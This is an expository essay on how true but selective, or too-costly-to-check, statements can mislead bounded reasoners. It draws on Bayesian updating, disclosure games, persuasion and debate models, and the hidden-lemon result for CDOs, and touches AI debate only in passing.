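# Computational bounds and misleading arguments that cannot be checked

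## How a reasoner can be misled without being lied to

A listener can hear only true statements and still come to believe something false. This happens partly because working out what a set of statements jointly implies takes time and memory, and both are limited for any real reasoner, human or machine. Economists have studied the problem in markets and courtrooms, where a speaker chooses which facts to disclose. Logicians have studied it in reasoners who learn mathematics one theorem at a time, and since 2018 AI researchers have encountered it in proposals to have two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

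A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times out of the listener's sight and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. A listener who treats this as three ordinary observations becomes about 89% confident that the coin favours heads. But the speaker had decided to mention every head and no tails, so the other seven flips were tails. Given all ten flips, the coin is about 94% likely to favour tails.

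The coin example comes from Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay about a speaker who may say only true things but may leave some out. It advises the listener to condition on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule reported heads on the fourth flip, and not only on the flip itself.

### Bayes' rule and coherence

The arithmetic behind those percentages is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. To update on a piece of evidence $e$, multiply the prior odds on a hypothesis $H$ by the ratio of how likely $e$ is if $H$ is true to how likely it is if $H$ is false:

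$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)}$$

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with a murder. At the start, Professor Plum is half as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer, so the odds are 1 : 2. The weapon is a lead pipe, which Plum would use 60% of the time and Scarlet 6%, a ratio of 10 : 1. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 10 : 2, or 5 : 1 that Plum is the killer.

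In the coin example, the odds start at 1 : 1. Each head doubles them in favour of a heads-favouring coin, and each tail halves them. Three heads give 8 : 1, which is the naive listener's 89%. That answer would be right if the speaker had chosen flips four, six and nine before looking. Three heads and seven tails give 1 : 16, or about 6%. Now suppose the speaker's rule was to name three heads, picked at random, whenever there were at least three. A heads-favouring coin produces three or more heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time and a tails-favouring coin about 70% of the time, so the same report, worded identically in all three cases, moves the odds here only to about 1.4 : 1, or 59%.

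Coherence concerns whether probabilities fit together at one moment, while Bayes' rule governs how they change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, coherent probabilities are never negative, they sum to 1 over the possibilities, and the probability of a proposition is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. Someone who gives a proposition .75 and its negation .30 violates these requirements. If she bets as she believes, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $105 to get back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens.

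What counts as a possibility under these axioms depends on the reasoner's logic. In full arithmetic, 23 × 17 is 391 in every possibility. But a reasoner whose logic covers only "and", "or" and "not" treats the sentence "23 × 17 = 391" as a single unit that could be true or false, and can give it a probability of 0.6 without breaking an axiom. Coherence is therefore relative to a logic, and a reasoner can be coherent with respect to a weak logic while missing much of what a stronger one implies.

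An ideal Bayesian reasoner updates by Bayes' rule and sees every logical consequence of its beliefs without any computation. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It is a side effect of how the usual formal models define knowledge. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella) explains that if an agent knows whatever holds in every world it considers possible, then it knows all tautologies and all the consequences of what it knows. Nobody is logically omniscient, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) points out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. A bounded reasoner, which is the ordinary kind, has limited computation and so misses some of what its beliefs imply.

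### What nobody can do to an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner's beliefs have a property that sharply limits what a speaker can achieve. Before it sees a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities it might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, equals the probability it holds now. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this in two lines. Either $H$ is true and $E$ occurs, or $H$ is true and $E$ does not, so

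$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

and the right-hand side is the average in question. The murder shows it at work. Plum's prior probability is 1/3, and the chance of finding a lead pipe is 24%. A pipe would raise Plum to 83%, and any other weapon would lower him to about 17.5%. Weight those by 24% and 76% and the result is 1/3 again. A detective may well expect that the evidence will probably clear Plum a little, but then she must also allow a smaller chance that it will count heavily against him.

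*Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that no strategy can, on average, shift such a reasoner's beliefs in a chosen direction. (*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) argues in the other direction, using the same equality to support Bayesian updating, on the ground that merely contemplating possible data adds no information.) For such a reasoner, a speaker's message and silence are both evidence. An ideal listener who knows that a speaker reports only heads will lower their estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads when the speaker reports few of them.

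A speaker still has some influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that the equality is the only limit: for any spread of later beliefs that averages out to the prior, some signal produces it. People's actions need not track their average belief, so a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run can get more convictions from a fully rational judge without changing the judge's average belief.

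The average equals the prior when it is calculated with the listener's own probabilities, but it can differ when calculated with the speaker's. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyzes the case where the two have different priors but agree on how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose Anne gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 30%, and a test will reveal the truth. Anne expects Bob to end up at 100% with probability 0.8 and at 0% otherwise, so she expects his belief to average 80%. With a less informative test, she expects an average between 30% and 80%. Bob expects his own belief to average 30% with either test. Anne can therefore sincerely expect to move Bob toward her view, but only because she thinks the claim is more likely to be true than he does.

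A model that treats people as ideal reasoners can represent a speaker who withholds information, but not one who hands over everything and relies on the listener being unable to process it. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from hearing a theorem, since it already gave the theorem probability 1. It learns no more from a four-hundred-step argument than from the premises, because it knew whether the conclusion followed as soon as it had them. A company that buries one damaging memo in a million pages has still disclosed the memo to an ideal reader.

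True reports can, however, mislead a bounded reasoner, as the coin example shows. The naive listener counts the heads he hears about and ignores the unreported flips, so a speaker who reports only heads can never lower the listener's confidence that the coin favours heads. Averaged over both kinds of coin and every possible run of ten flips, that confidence rises from 50% to about 93%. The speaker does not need to know which kind of coin it is.

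### What counts as being misled

Let $b$ be a reasoner's probability for a claim before a message, $b'$ its probability afterwards, and $q$ the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by full computation from the same prior and the same evidence, including the message. The message misleads the reasoner if $b'$ is further from $q$ than $b$ was. The truth would be a worse standard than $q$ because honest evidence can point to the wrong conclusion by chance. For example, a coin that favours tails can land heads seven times out of ten, and a listener who sees all ten flips and concludes that it favours heads has made no mistake.

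For the naive listener, $b$ is 50% and $b'$ is 89%. If he knew the speaker's rule, $q$ is 6%. If he did not, $q$ is what an ideal reasoner would get by considering every rule the speaker might have followed, which is harder to calculate and less extreme.

Being misled in this sense is not always a failing. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, considers someone who has correctly worked out that 23 × 17 is 391 and then gets evidence that they made a mistake. For an ideal reasoner there can be no evidence against a necessary truth, so its probability stays at 1. Schwarz thinks an ordinary person should become less confident, and that seems right, even though by the definition above the evidence has misled that person. Similarly, he thinks a reader should not become confident in a surprising hypothesis when statistical data strongly support it but seeing this takes an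 analysis the reader has no time to do. Ideal standards specify what the evidence supports, but a bounded reasoner has no way to follow an instruction to simply believe whatever that is.

The definition also fails for some mathematical sentences. If the reasoner's axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, full computation does not determine its probability. The trolling theorems of 2016 to 2018 show that, for such sentences, someone can push the probability as high or as low as he likes by choosing the order in which he presents true statements.

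Three kinds of failure come up throughout the subject, and it is easy to run them together:

- Selection among truths. A drug company runs twenty trials and publishes the three that went well. Every published figure is correct, and readers who forget the other seventeen overrate the drug.
- An argument with a flaw nobody can locate. A report argues in four hundred steps, each resting on an estimate, that an unsafe dam will hold. Something in it must be wrong, but neither its author nor its critics can find out which step.
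- A claim too costly to verify. A colleague announces in good faith, but wrongly, that a certain 600-digit number has exactly two prime factors. Nobody who hears this can factor the number, and they take his word for it.

A different remedy would help in each case. A rival who publishes the seventeen missing trials undoes the damage done by the drug company. Adversarial courts rest on this theory, and Read the Sequences judges two opposed advocates almost as good as one curious inquirer, as long as the question really has two sides. A rival helps much less against the dam report, because all four hundred steps are already on the page. Researchers on AI debate call an argument like the report's an obfuscated argument. If the colleague were right and had the two factors, he could share them, and anyone with a computer could check them in moments.

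### Some terms from complexity theory

That last asymmetry, between finding an answer and checking one, is the central idea in computational complexity, which studies how the resources a problem needs grow with its size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps. Aaronson says the best known method for the reverse task, factoring an $n$-digit number, takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. Theorists call polynomial-time algorithms "efficient". The label is rough, since an algorithm taking $n^{10000}$ steps would qualify and be useless, but it has fitted well in practice.

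P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could immediately name the prime factors of 1591, even though the two questions have the same content. Aaronson takes this as a hint about logical omniscience. He proposes that knowing something is largely a matter of having a fast method for answering a whole family of questions, and someone can have a fast method for multiplying without one for factoring.

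Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. In a fully formal proof, each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so checking it takes polynomial time. Finding a proof of $n$ symbols by brute force means trying about $2^n$ strings, which for $n = 1000$ would take longer than the universe will last. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that there is no general shortcut, which is the conjecture that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Ordinary arguments, like the one about the dam, rarely consist of steps that a simple rule can check.

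PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, because a machine can try every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but no one has proved it. A typical PSPACE problem is to determine who wins a two-player game that ends within a polynomial number of moves. The first player can force a win if she has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on until she wins. One winning line of play doesn't prove she can force a win, because the opponent might have replied differently. A full strategy would prove it, but writing one down can take exponential length.

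Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no program always halts with the right answer, even with unlimited time and memory. In the 1930s Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can sort mathematical statements into those that can be proved in a formal system, those that can be disproved and those that can be neither. An ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of its axioms could sort them, so no computer, however fast, could be an ideal reasoner about mathematics.

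Another way to measure the work a problem requires is to count queries to a black box, which a procedure can question but cannot look inside. Suppose a box accepts a million possible inputs and returns "yes" for at most one of them. Being certain that it never returns "yes" requires trying all million, however fast the processor is. The theory of AI debate treats human judgment as such a box and counts each simple question to a person as a query.

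## True but selective reports to an ideal listener, 1981 to 2011

Economists began with a listener who has no computational limits, and asked how much a speaker gains by choosing which truths to tell. In 1981 they concluded that a seller gains nothing by doing this with a buyer, as long as several assumptions hold.

### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose a new battery lasts 2, 4, 6 or 8 hours, and buyers think the four equally likely. The maker knows the true figure. He can publish a certified test result or keep quiet, but he can't fake a result. The more hours buyers expect, the more batteries they order.

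If makers of all four kinds stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 5 hours. Makers of 6-hour and 8-hour batteries would then do better by publishing. Once they publish, only the 2-hour and 4-hour makers are silent, so buyers expect silent makers' batteries to last 3 hours. The 4-hour maker then does better by publishing too, which leaves only the 2-hour maker silent, and buyers take silence to mean 2 hours. Economists call this process unravelling.

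Vague claims don't help the maker either. If he certifies "at least 4 hours", buyers conclude that the battery lasts exactly 4, because a maker whose battery lasted 6 hours would have certified 6.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the general result for a salesman who holds any number of facts about his product and earns more the more the buyer orders. His report can be as vague as he likes but must be true. Call his data $x$, his report $r(x)$ and the product's quality $\theta$. The salesman could always have shown everything. So in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, his report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would:

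$$E[\theta\mid x]\;\le\;E[\theta\mid r(x)]\quad\text{for every } x$$

An ideal buyer's estimates average out to her starting estimate, no matter how the salesman chooses his reports. Both sides of the inequality therefore have the same average, $E[\theta]$. If the left side were ever smaller, its average would be smaller. So the two sides are always equal, and the report gives the buyer everything in the data that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

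The proof works only if the buyer responds to what she hears. Otherwise there is another equilibrium, in which she ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring her to act in her own interest after any report. She then adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withheld is as bad as his report allows.

Unravelling can stop if any of these assumptions fails:

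- Reports are verifiable. If a 2-hour maker could claim 8 hours as easily as anyone else, buyers would have no reason to believe the claim.
- Publishing is free. Suppose certification costs a maker as much as a drop of 1.5 hours in what buyers expect. A 4-hour maker would raise their estimate from 3 hours to 4 by publishing, which isn't worth the cost, so he stays silent.
- Buyers know what the maker could have shown. Suppose half of all makers never tested their batteries. Buyers then expect about 4.3 hours from a silent maker, and a 4-hour maker prefers to hide among the untested.
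- Buyers know what the maker wants. Silence means something different if he might be trying to make the battery look worse than it is, say to lower its value for tax.
- Buyers respond to small differences. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can fail when the buyer chooses only between buying and not buying. If she buys whenever she expects at least 4.5 hours, all four makers can stay silent. She expects 5 hours and buys, so none of them has a reason to publish.
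- Buyers draw the inference. Someone who reads nothing into silence goes on expecting 5 hours from a silent maker, so the 2-hour and 4-hour makers never publish.

Only the last of these failures misleads anyone in the sense defined earlier. When half the makers are untested, ideal buyers overrate the silent 2-hour and 4-hour batteries but underrate the untested ones, and the errors cancel on average. The buyer who ignores silence overrates some batteries and underrates none, so across the four kinds she expects an average of 6 hours when the true average is 5.

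### The clever arguer

Silence is harder to interpret when the speaker also says a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes two sealed boxes up for auction, one of which contains a diamond. Various imperfect signs hint at which box it is. For instance, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer invites the two owners to bid for his services and promises to argue that the winner's box has the diamond.

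The essay on filtered evidence at Read the Sequences adds that the arguer is allowed to make only true statements and that the listener can't inspect the boxes. Each sign he mentions is real evidence, but if she simply updates on each one, an arguer with enough signs to pick from can make her believe whatever he likes.

For an example of where this goes wrong, suppose there are four signs, each independently pointing to the right box three times out of four. The owner of box B has hired the arguer, who names every sign that points to B, in random order, and then stops. The listener knows all this. The table gives the probability that B has the diamond.

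| Signs named | Updating on the signs alone | Ideal listener, before he says whether there are more | Ideal listener, after he stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 75% | 59% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A listener who updates on the signs alone triples the odds on B each time, so two signs take her from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. An ideal listener who has heard two signs and sees the arguer stop knows that the other two point to A, so the four signs cancel out and she is back at 50%. If the arguer hasn't stopped yet, she knows only that at least two signs point to B. That happens 95% of the time when B has the diamond and 26% of the time when it doesn't, so she gives B a 78% chance of having it.

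The essay on filtered evidence appears on LessWrong, an online forum, where one commenter suggested that the listener should lower her estimate as soon as she learns that an arguer is about to speak. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that her probability should start at 50%, rise with each point, and drop sharply when the arguer says "therefore", because that rules out further points. Another commenter supported him with the case of an arguer who announces his conclusion and is immediately struck by lightning. The listener has learned almost nothing about the boxes, so she should stay very close to 50%.

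The essay also discusses the Monty Hall problem, where the right conclusion depends on the speaker's rule, as it did in the coin example. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. She could see this under any of three rules. If the host always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, door 3 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when she has picked the prize, she should stay with door 1.

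In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that a hired arguer's convincing case is some evidence for its conclusion, because convincing cases are hard to make, and usually harder for false claims than for true ones.

How much evidence an argument provides depends on how easily the arguer could have made the same case for an empty box. Suppose three signs are enough to convince the listener. If there are four signs in total, the arguer can produce three for B 74% of the time when B has the diamond and 5% of the time when it doesn't, so hearing them multiplies the odds on B by more than fourteen. But if there are forty signs and the listener has time to hear only three, the arguer can find three for B at least 99.9% of the time whichever box has the diamond, and she learns almost nothing from his success.

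The opposite mistake is to use filtering as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Read the Sequences warns that someone who already knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments for their own side. An opponent's selective case gives them no reason to imagine unheard facts in their favour, and the facts the opponent presents still count. According to a comment under *The Bottom Line*, the essay was mainly about what people should infer from their own conclusions, and was never meant as a general way to discount other people's arguments.

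### The prosecutor who chooses the investigation

A speaker who has to report everything he finds can still choose what to look for. In the central example of Kamenica and Gentzkow, a judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. She cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor only wants convictions. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

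Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7, which gives 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants incriminated. The judge knows that an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts all 60, although she also knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

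The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she will convict at most one innocent defendant for each guilty one. Her final belief in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages 30%, as it must to match her initial belief.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict switches at 50% instead of changing gradually with her belief in guilt. Evidence that clears a defendant doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway. To find the best result for any such speaker, Kamenica and Gentzkow graph his payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. The curve's height at the prior is the most he can achieve on average. Here the payoff is zero below 50% and one from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from zero at no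 chance of guilt to one at 50%. At the prior of 30%, its height is 0.6. If the prosecutor's reward were proportional to the judge's confidence in guilt, no investigation would raise it on average.

By the definition used here, this judge is never misled, because her belief after each report is exactly the one that full computation from the same evidence would give. Of the defendants she thinks are 50% likely to be guilty, half are. But the prosecutor still steers her into convicting 30 innocent people whom a perfect investigation would have cleared. Nor does the investigation increase her number of correct verdicts. She gets 70 out of 100 right, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone.

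The conviction rate depends on the judge giving equal weight to the two errors. If she required 90% confidence to convict, the prosecutor could add only one innocent defendant for every nine guilty ones, and the rate would be about 33%. Robertson studies judges who mind wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals, and finds that the prosecutor benefits even when this aversion is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it.

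The prosecutor also has to choose the investigation before he knows its result. Titova and Zhang show that the 60% conviction rate isn't an equilibrium if he learns whether the defendant is guilty before deciding what to say. When the defendant is innocent, he would always send the message that leads to conviction, but the original plan has him send it only three times in seven. As in the battery argument, he then proves guilt whenever he can, the judge takes anything less as a sign of innocence, and the conviction rate falls back to 30%.

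This changes when cases differ in more ways than guilt and innocence. Suppose the 100 defendants can be told apart, and a particular group of 60 contains the 30 guilty and 30 of the innocent. When a defendant belongs to this group, the prosecutor can truthfully say so, and the judge convicts. He can't truthfully say it about the other 40, and she treats any other vague statement with suspicion. This is an equilibrium with 60 convictions, and it doesn't require him to commit to anything beforehand. Titova and Zhang prove that when the listener has only two options and the facts vary continuously, a speaker limited to verifiable statements can always do as well as one who commits beforehand.

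### When a rival protects a naive listener

The prosecutor faced no opponent, though courts usually supply one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competing parties together reveal all the relevant information. If the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what each party wants, competition may be unnecessary, as the battery market shows. If the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough.

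Competition between informed parties can be enough to bring out the facts when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition Milgrom and Roberts use, which is that some party must want the facts known, whatever they turn out to be. A rival manufacturer that loses sales when buyers overrate a 2-hour battery will publish the test result, but another shop that stocks the same battery won't. In the diamond auction, suppose the owner of A hires a second arguer who can see the same signs. A listener who updates on the signs alone now hears all four. If they split evenly, she ends at 50%, as an ideal listener would, whereas the first arguer alone would have left her at 90%.

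Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition can protect a naive listener who is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A plausible reason is that a bad decision then hurts at least one party, and that party has a motive to supply the missing fact.

In other settings, competition and scepticism are enough only together. For example, a steel company and a concrete company might bid to build a bridge. Each will point out the weaknesses of the other's material, but if both know that too few people would use the bridge, neither will mention it. A naive town council will hear a vigorous debate about materials and build the bridge, while a sceptical one will wonder why neither company brought any traffic figures.

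In later models, naive listeners do well in some settings and badly in others. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a jury that starts with biased beliefs and treats selected evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to pay to produce evidence. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model "cursed" consumers, who infer too little from a firm's silence. Competition doesn't always protect them from exploitation, and information campaigns and mandatory disclosure laws can make consumers worse off. Two firms with poor products may both prefer that customers learn nothing, whereas opposing litigants can't both gain from the same mistaken verdict.

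### What the listener has to compute

The results for ideal listeners depend on the listener understanding the speaker's strategy as well as updating by Bayes' rule. Little (2023), in a review of formal models of persuasion, restricts the analysis to listeners who do both, whom he calls fully rational. A battery buyer has to work out which makers would stay silent, and the diamond bidder has to count the ways an arguer could have ended up with exactly two signs. Both calculations are easy here because the examples have only four quality levels and four signs.

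In a second version of Milgrom's sales game, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, he reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one she was shown. Similarly, an arguer allowed to name only two of the four signs would leave an ideal listener at 78% after naming two for B, since the remaining signs could point either way. The listener has less information than before but isn't misled, because she still reasons perfectly about what she didn't hear.

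That reasoning can take an enormous amount of computation. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the buyer works backwards from a report to every set of facts that would have led the salesman to make it. A company with thirty divisions, each doing well or badly, has about a billion possible combinations of results. To interpret its annual statement exactly, an investor may have to check, for each combination, whether the company would have issued this statement. The company's choice depends on how it expects investors to interpret the statement, so she has to solve for both at once. Producing the statement from the results may be quick even when inferring the possible results from the statement is slow, just as multiplying two large primes is much faster than factoring their product. Milgrom's buyer does all of this without effort, and since 2020 researchers have studied whether a computer could always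 do it.

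## Limits on checking in economic models, from 2001

Economists later built models that limit how much a listener can take in. Suppose two friends argue about which of two television channels, A or B, is better, while a third listens. An expert has compared the channels on each of the five weekdays, and the better channel is the one that wins on more days. The two who are arguing have read all five of the expert's reports, but the listener has read none and has time to hear only two.

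*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) looks for the debating rules that most often lead such a listener to the right answer. A debater may cite only reports that favour his own channel and can't misquote them. Each of the five days could favour either channel, which gives 32 possible patterns, all equally likely. If the listener had time for three reports, he could ask one debater for three favourable ones and always reach the right answer.

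### Which two arguments to hear

| Debate | Wrong verdicts in 32 patterns |
|---|---|
| Only A's supporter speaks, and any two favourable days win | 10 |
| Only A's supporter speaks, and he needs two neighbouring days (Friday counts as next to Monday) | 5 |
| Only A's supporter speaks, and he needs two days from Monday to Wednesday, or else Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Both cite one day at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
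| A's supporter cites one day and B's supporter replies with one, under the best rule | 3 |

If any two favourable days are enough to win, A's supporter wins wrongly in all ten patterns where exactly two days favour A. A better rule splits the week into two groups and requires two favourable days from the same group. A still wins whenever it should, because any three days must include two from the same group. It wins wrongly only in the four patterns where exactly two days favour A and both are in the same group.

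Allowing a reply brings the count down to three, if the listener uses this rule:

| A's supporter cites | B's supporter wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Here Monday and Wednesday are each a losing reply to the other, which looks inconsistent because the two reports carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair.

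The proof is by counting. A's supporter can win with an opening only if A also won on every day that would answer it. Opening with Monday wins when A has Monday and Tuesday, and opening with Tuesday wins when A has Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. A two-day combination produces one wrong verdict, when A has only those days, but it gives A a deserved win in three of the ten patterns where A has exactly three days. A three-day combination produces no wrong win but gives A a deserved win in only one of those ten patterns. With five openings, every mix of combinations leaves at least three wrong verdicts. The best mixes allow at most eight winning replies, and there are ten pairs of days, so at least two pairs have no winning reply in either order.

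The rule also fits what the listener can infer from a reply. If B's supporter answers Monday with Wednesday, he evidently couldn't cite Tuesday, so A won on both Monday and Tuesday and is the better channel with probability 75%. If he answers with Thursday, he evidently couldn't cite Wednesday either, and A has certainly won. Even in the three patterns he gets wrong, the listener isn't misled, like Milgrom's buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts.

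People seem to sense that the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people whether to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday or one about Thursday, and 69% chose Wednesday. They asked another 62 which city's improving education would best counter evidence that education was declining in Amsterdam, and 78% chose Brussels over Manila, Cairo and Mexico City. But such habits fall well short of the best rule. Requiring debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, gives seven wrong verdicts, which is worse than letting only one side speak.

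So far, the debaters can only cite evidence. If A's supporter may also make claims without evidence, the following debate never produces a wrong verdict. A's supporter names three days on which he says A won, and B's supporter wins if he shows that B won on one of them. The listener examines at most one report. AI debate later relied on the same idea, which works only if the opponent can find the false claim.

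### Bad loans hidden in public lists

Sometimes only the speaker can find the flaw in an argument. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) describe a seller who can hide bad loans from buyers even while publishing exactly what each of his products contains. They first presented the result in 2010.

Collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, are bundles of loans cut into slices called tranches. In an example from the magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a bank bundles 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million, and the bank keeps the rest. Suppose borrowers default independently, and only the bank knows whether the default rate is 10% or 15%. The difference matters a great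 deal to someone buying the whole bundle, which is worth $90 million at the lower rate and $85 million at the higher one, but hardly at all to the buyer of the senior tranche, whose expected payment falls by only about $150,000.

Bundling should therefore protect buyers when the seller knows more about the loans than they do, but Arora and colleagues show that it can fail when the seller makes thousands of bundles and chooses the loans in each. In their model, the seller has many classes of loans, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In most classes, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. A few classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, and only the seller knows which classes these are.

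Suppose each product pools 10,000 loans, all from different classes, and pays a fixed amount unless more than 5,150 of them default. Without lemons, about 5,000 will default, give or take 50, and the product fails about once in 750 times. If the seller puts in 600 lemons, or 6% of the pool, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300 and the product fails 99.9% of the time. A seller can therefore do much more damage by concentrating his lemons in a few products, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap, than by spreading them evenly. He profits because he keeps whatever the loans pay beyond what he owes on the products.

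The products and classes of loans can be represented as a graph, with a dot for each product, a dot for each class, and a line between them whenever the product contains a loan from the class. If the seller fills the pools at random, the lines are spread fairly evenly. To find a booby trap, a buyer would have to look for a dense subgraph, which is a group of products and a group of classes with far more lines between them than chance would produce.

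A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every group of classes to see whether some set of products draws on it too heavily. Random pools almost never contain a dense subgraph of the relevant size, so this search would show whether the seller had planted one. But there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000, and no known faster method works if the seller chooses the size of the planted subgraph carefully.

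To a buyer who can't do this search, trapped pools look the same as random ones. The published lists don't mislead him, because they don't change his beliefs. He is misled if he believes the seller's claim to have filled the pools at random. He has the evidence against that claim, but checking it takes too much computation.

### What the buyer loses

Arora and colleagues measure the loss by how far the expected payout falls when there are lemons and the seller places them to his own advantage. The table gives their formulas for $n$ lemon classes out of $N$, with $M$ products of $D$ loans each. The figures are for a million classes and 100,000 products of 10,000 loans each.

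| What the buyer holds | Loss with random pools | Loss with a hidden trap |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $n$ | $n$ |
| All-or-nothing products | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$, or $0.1n$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$, or $3.2n$ |
| Senior tranches | $nN/(MD)$, or $0.001n$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$, or $0.03n$ |

The formulas omit constant factors, so they show roughly how the cases compare but can't be used to price a real product. All-or-nothing products cut the loss to a tenth if the pools are random, but triple it if there is a trap. The loss can exceed the value of the lemons because a few hundred of them cancel the payout from thousands of good loans. A senior tranche loses value gradually, so each lemon costs the buyer at most one loan's payment, but a trap still makes the loss about thirty times larger. When all-or-nothing CDOs are built from other all-or-nothing CDOs, a trap can raise the loss from almost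 nothing to almost the entire payout.

Suspicious buyers avoid overpaying, but honest sellers suffer because they have no known way to prove that there is no trap. Arora and colleagues use assumed figures to work through the case of a seller who needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents. His private information costs him 6.2% of the loans' full value if he sells them directly, and 1% if he can put them all into one CDO. If he has to make many products, the cost is 2.3% when buyers can check for traps and 8.5% when they can't. He would lose 9% by selling nothing.

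Buyers may be unable to prove tampering even after the loans have defaulted. If lemons always default, the defaults reveal the tampering. But if lemons only default more often, and many good classes happen to do just as badly, the tampering may stay hidden. Arora and colleagues prove this for a related model, under a similar assumption about what computers can't do.

None of this shows that a bank planted such a trap before the crash of 2008, and Arora and colleagues say that the lack of public trading records would make their theory hard to test. The best-known allegation was that Goldman Sachs worked with an investor betting against the mortgages in its Abacus product to pick especially bad ones, and hiding that from buyers would not require a difficult computation.

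### What the result assumes

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything else in NP. Finding dense subgraphs is NP-complete, and Mother Jones published an account of the derivatives result in those terms. But NP-completeness is about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm handles every graph, but nearly all graphs could still be easy. The seller's graph is random, with a trap added, so he needs typical graphs of that kind to be hard. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) pointed out that the result depends on an assumption about this average case.

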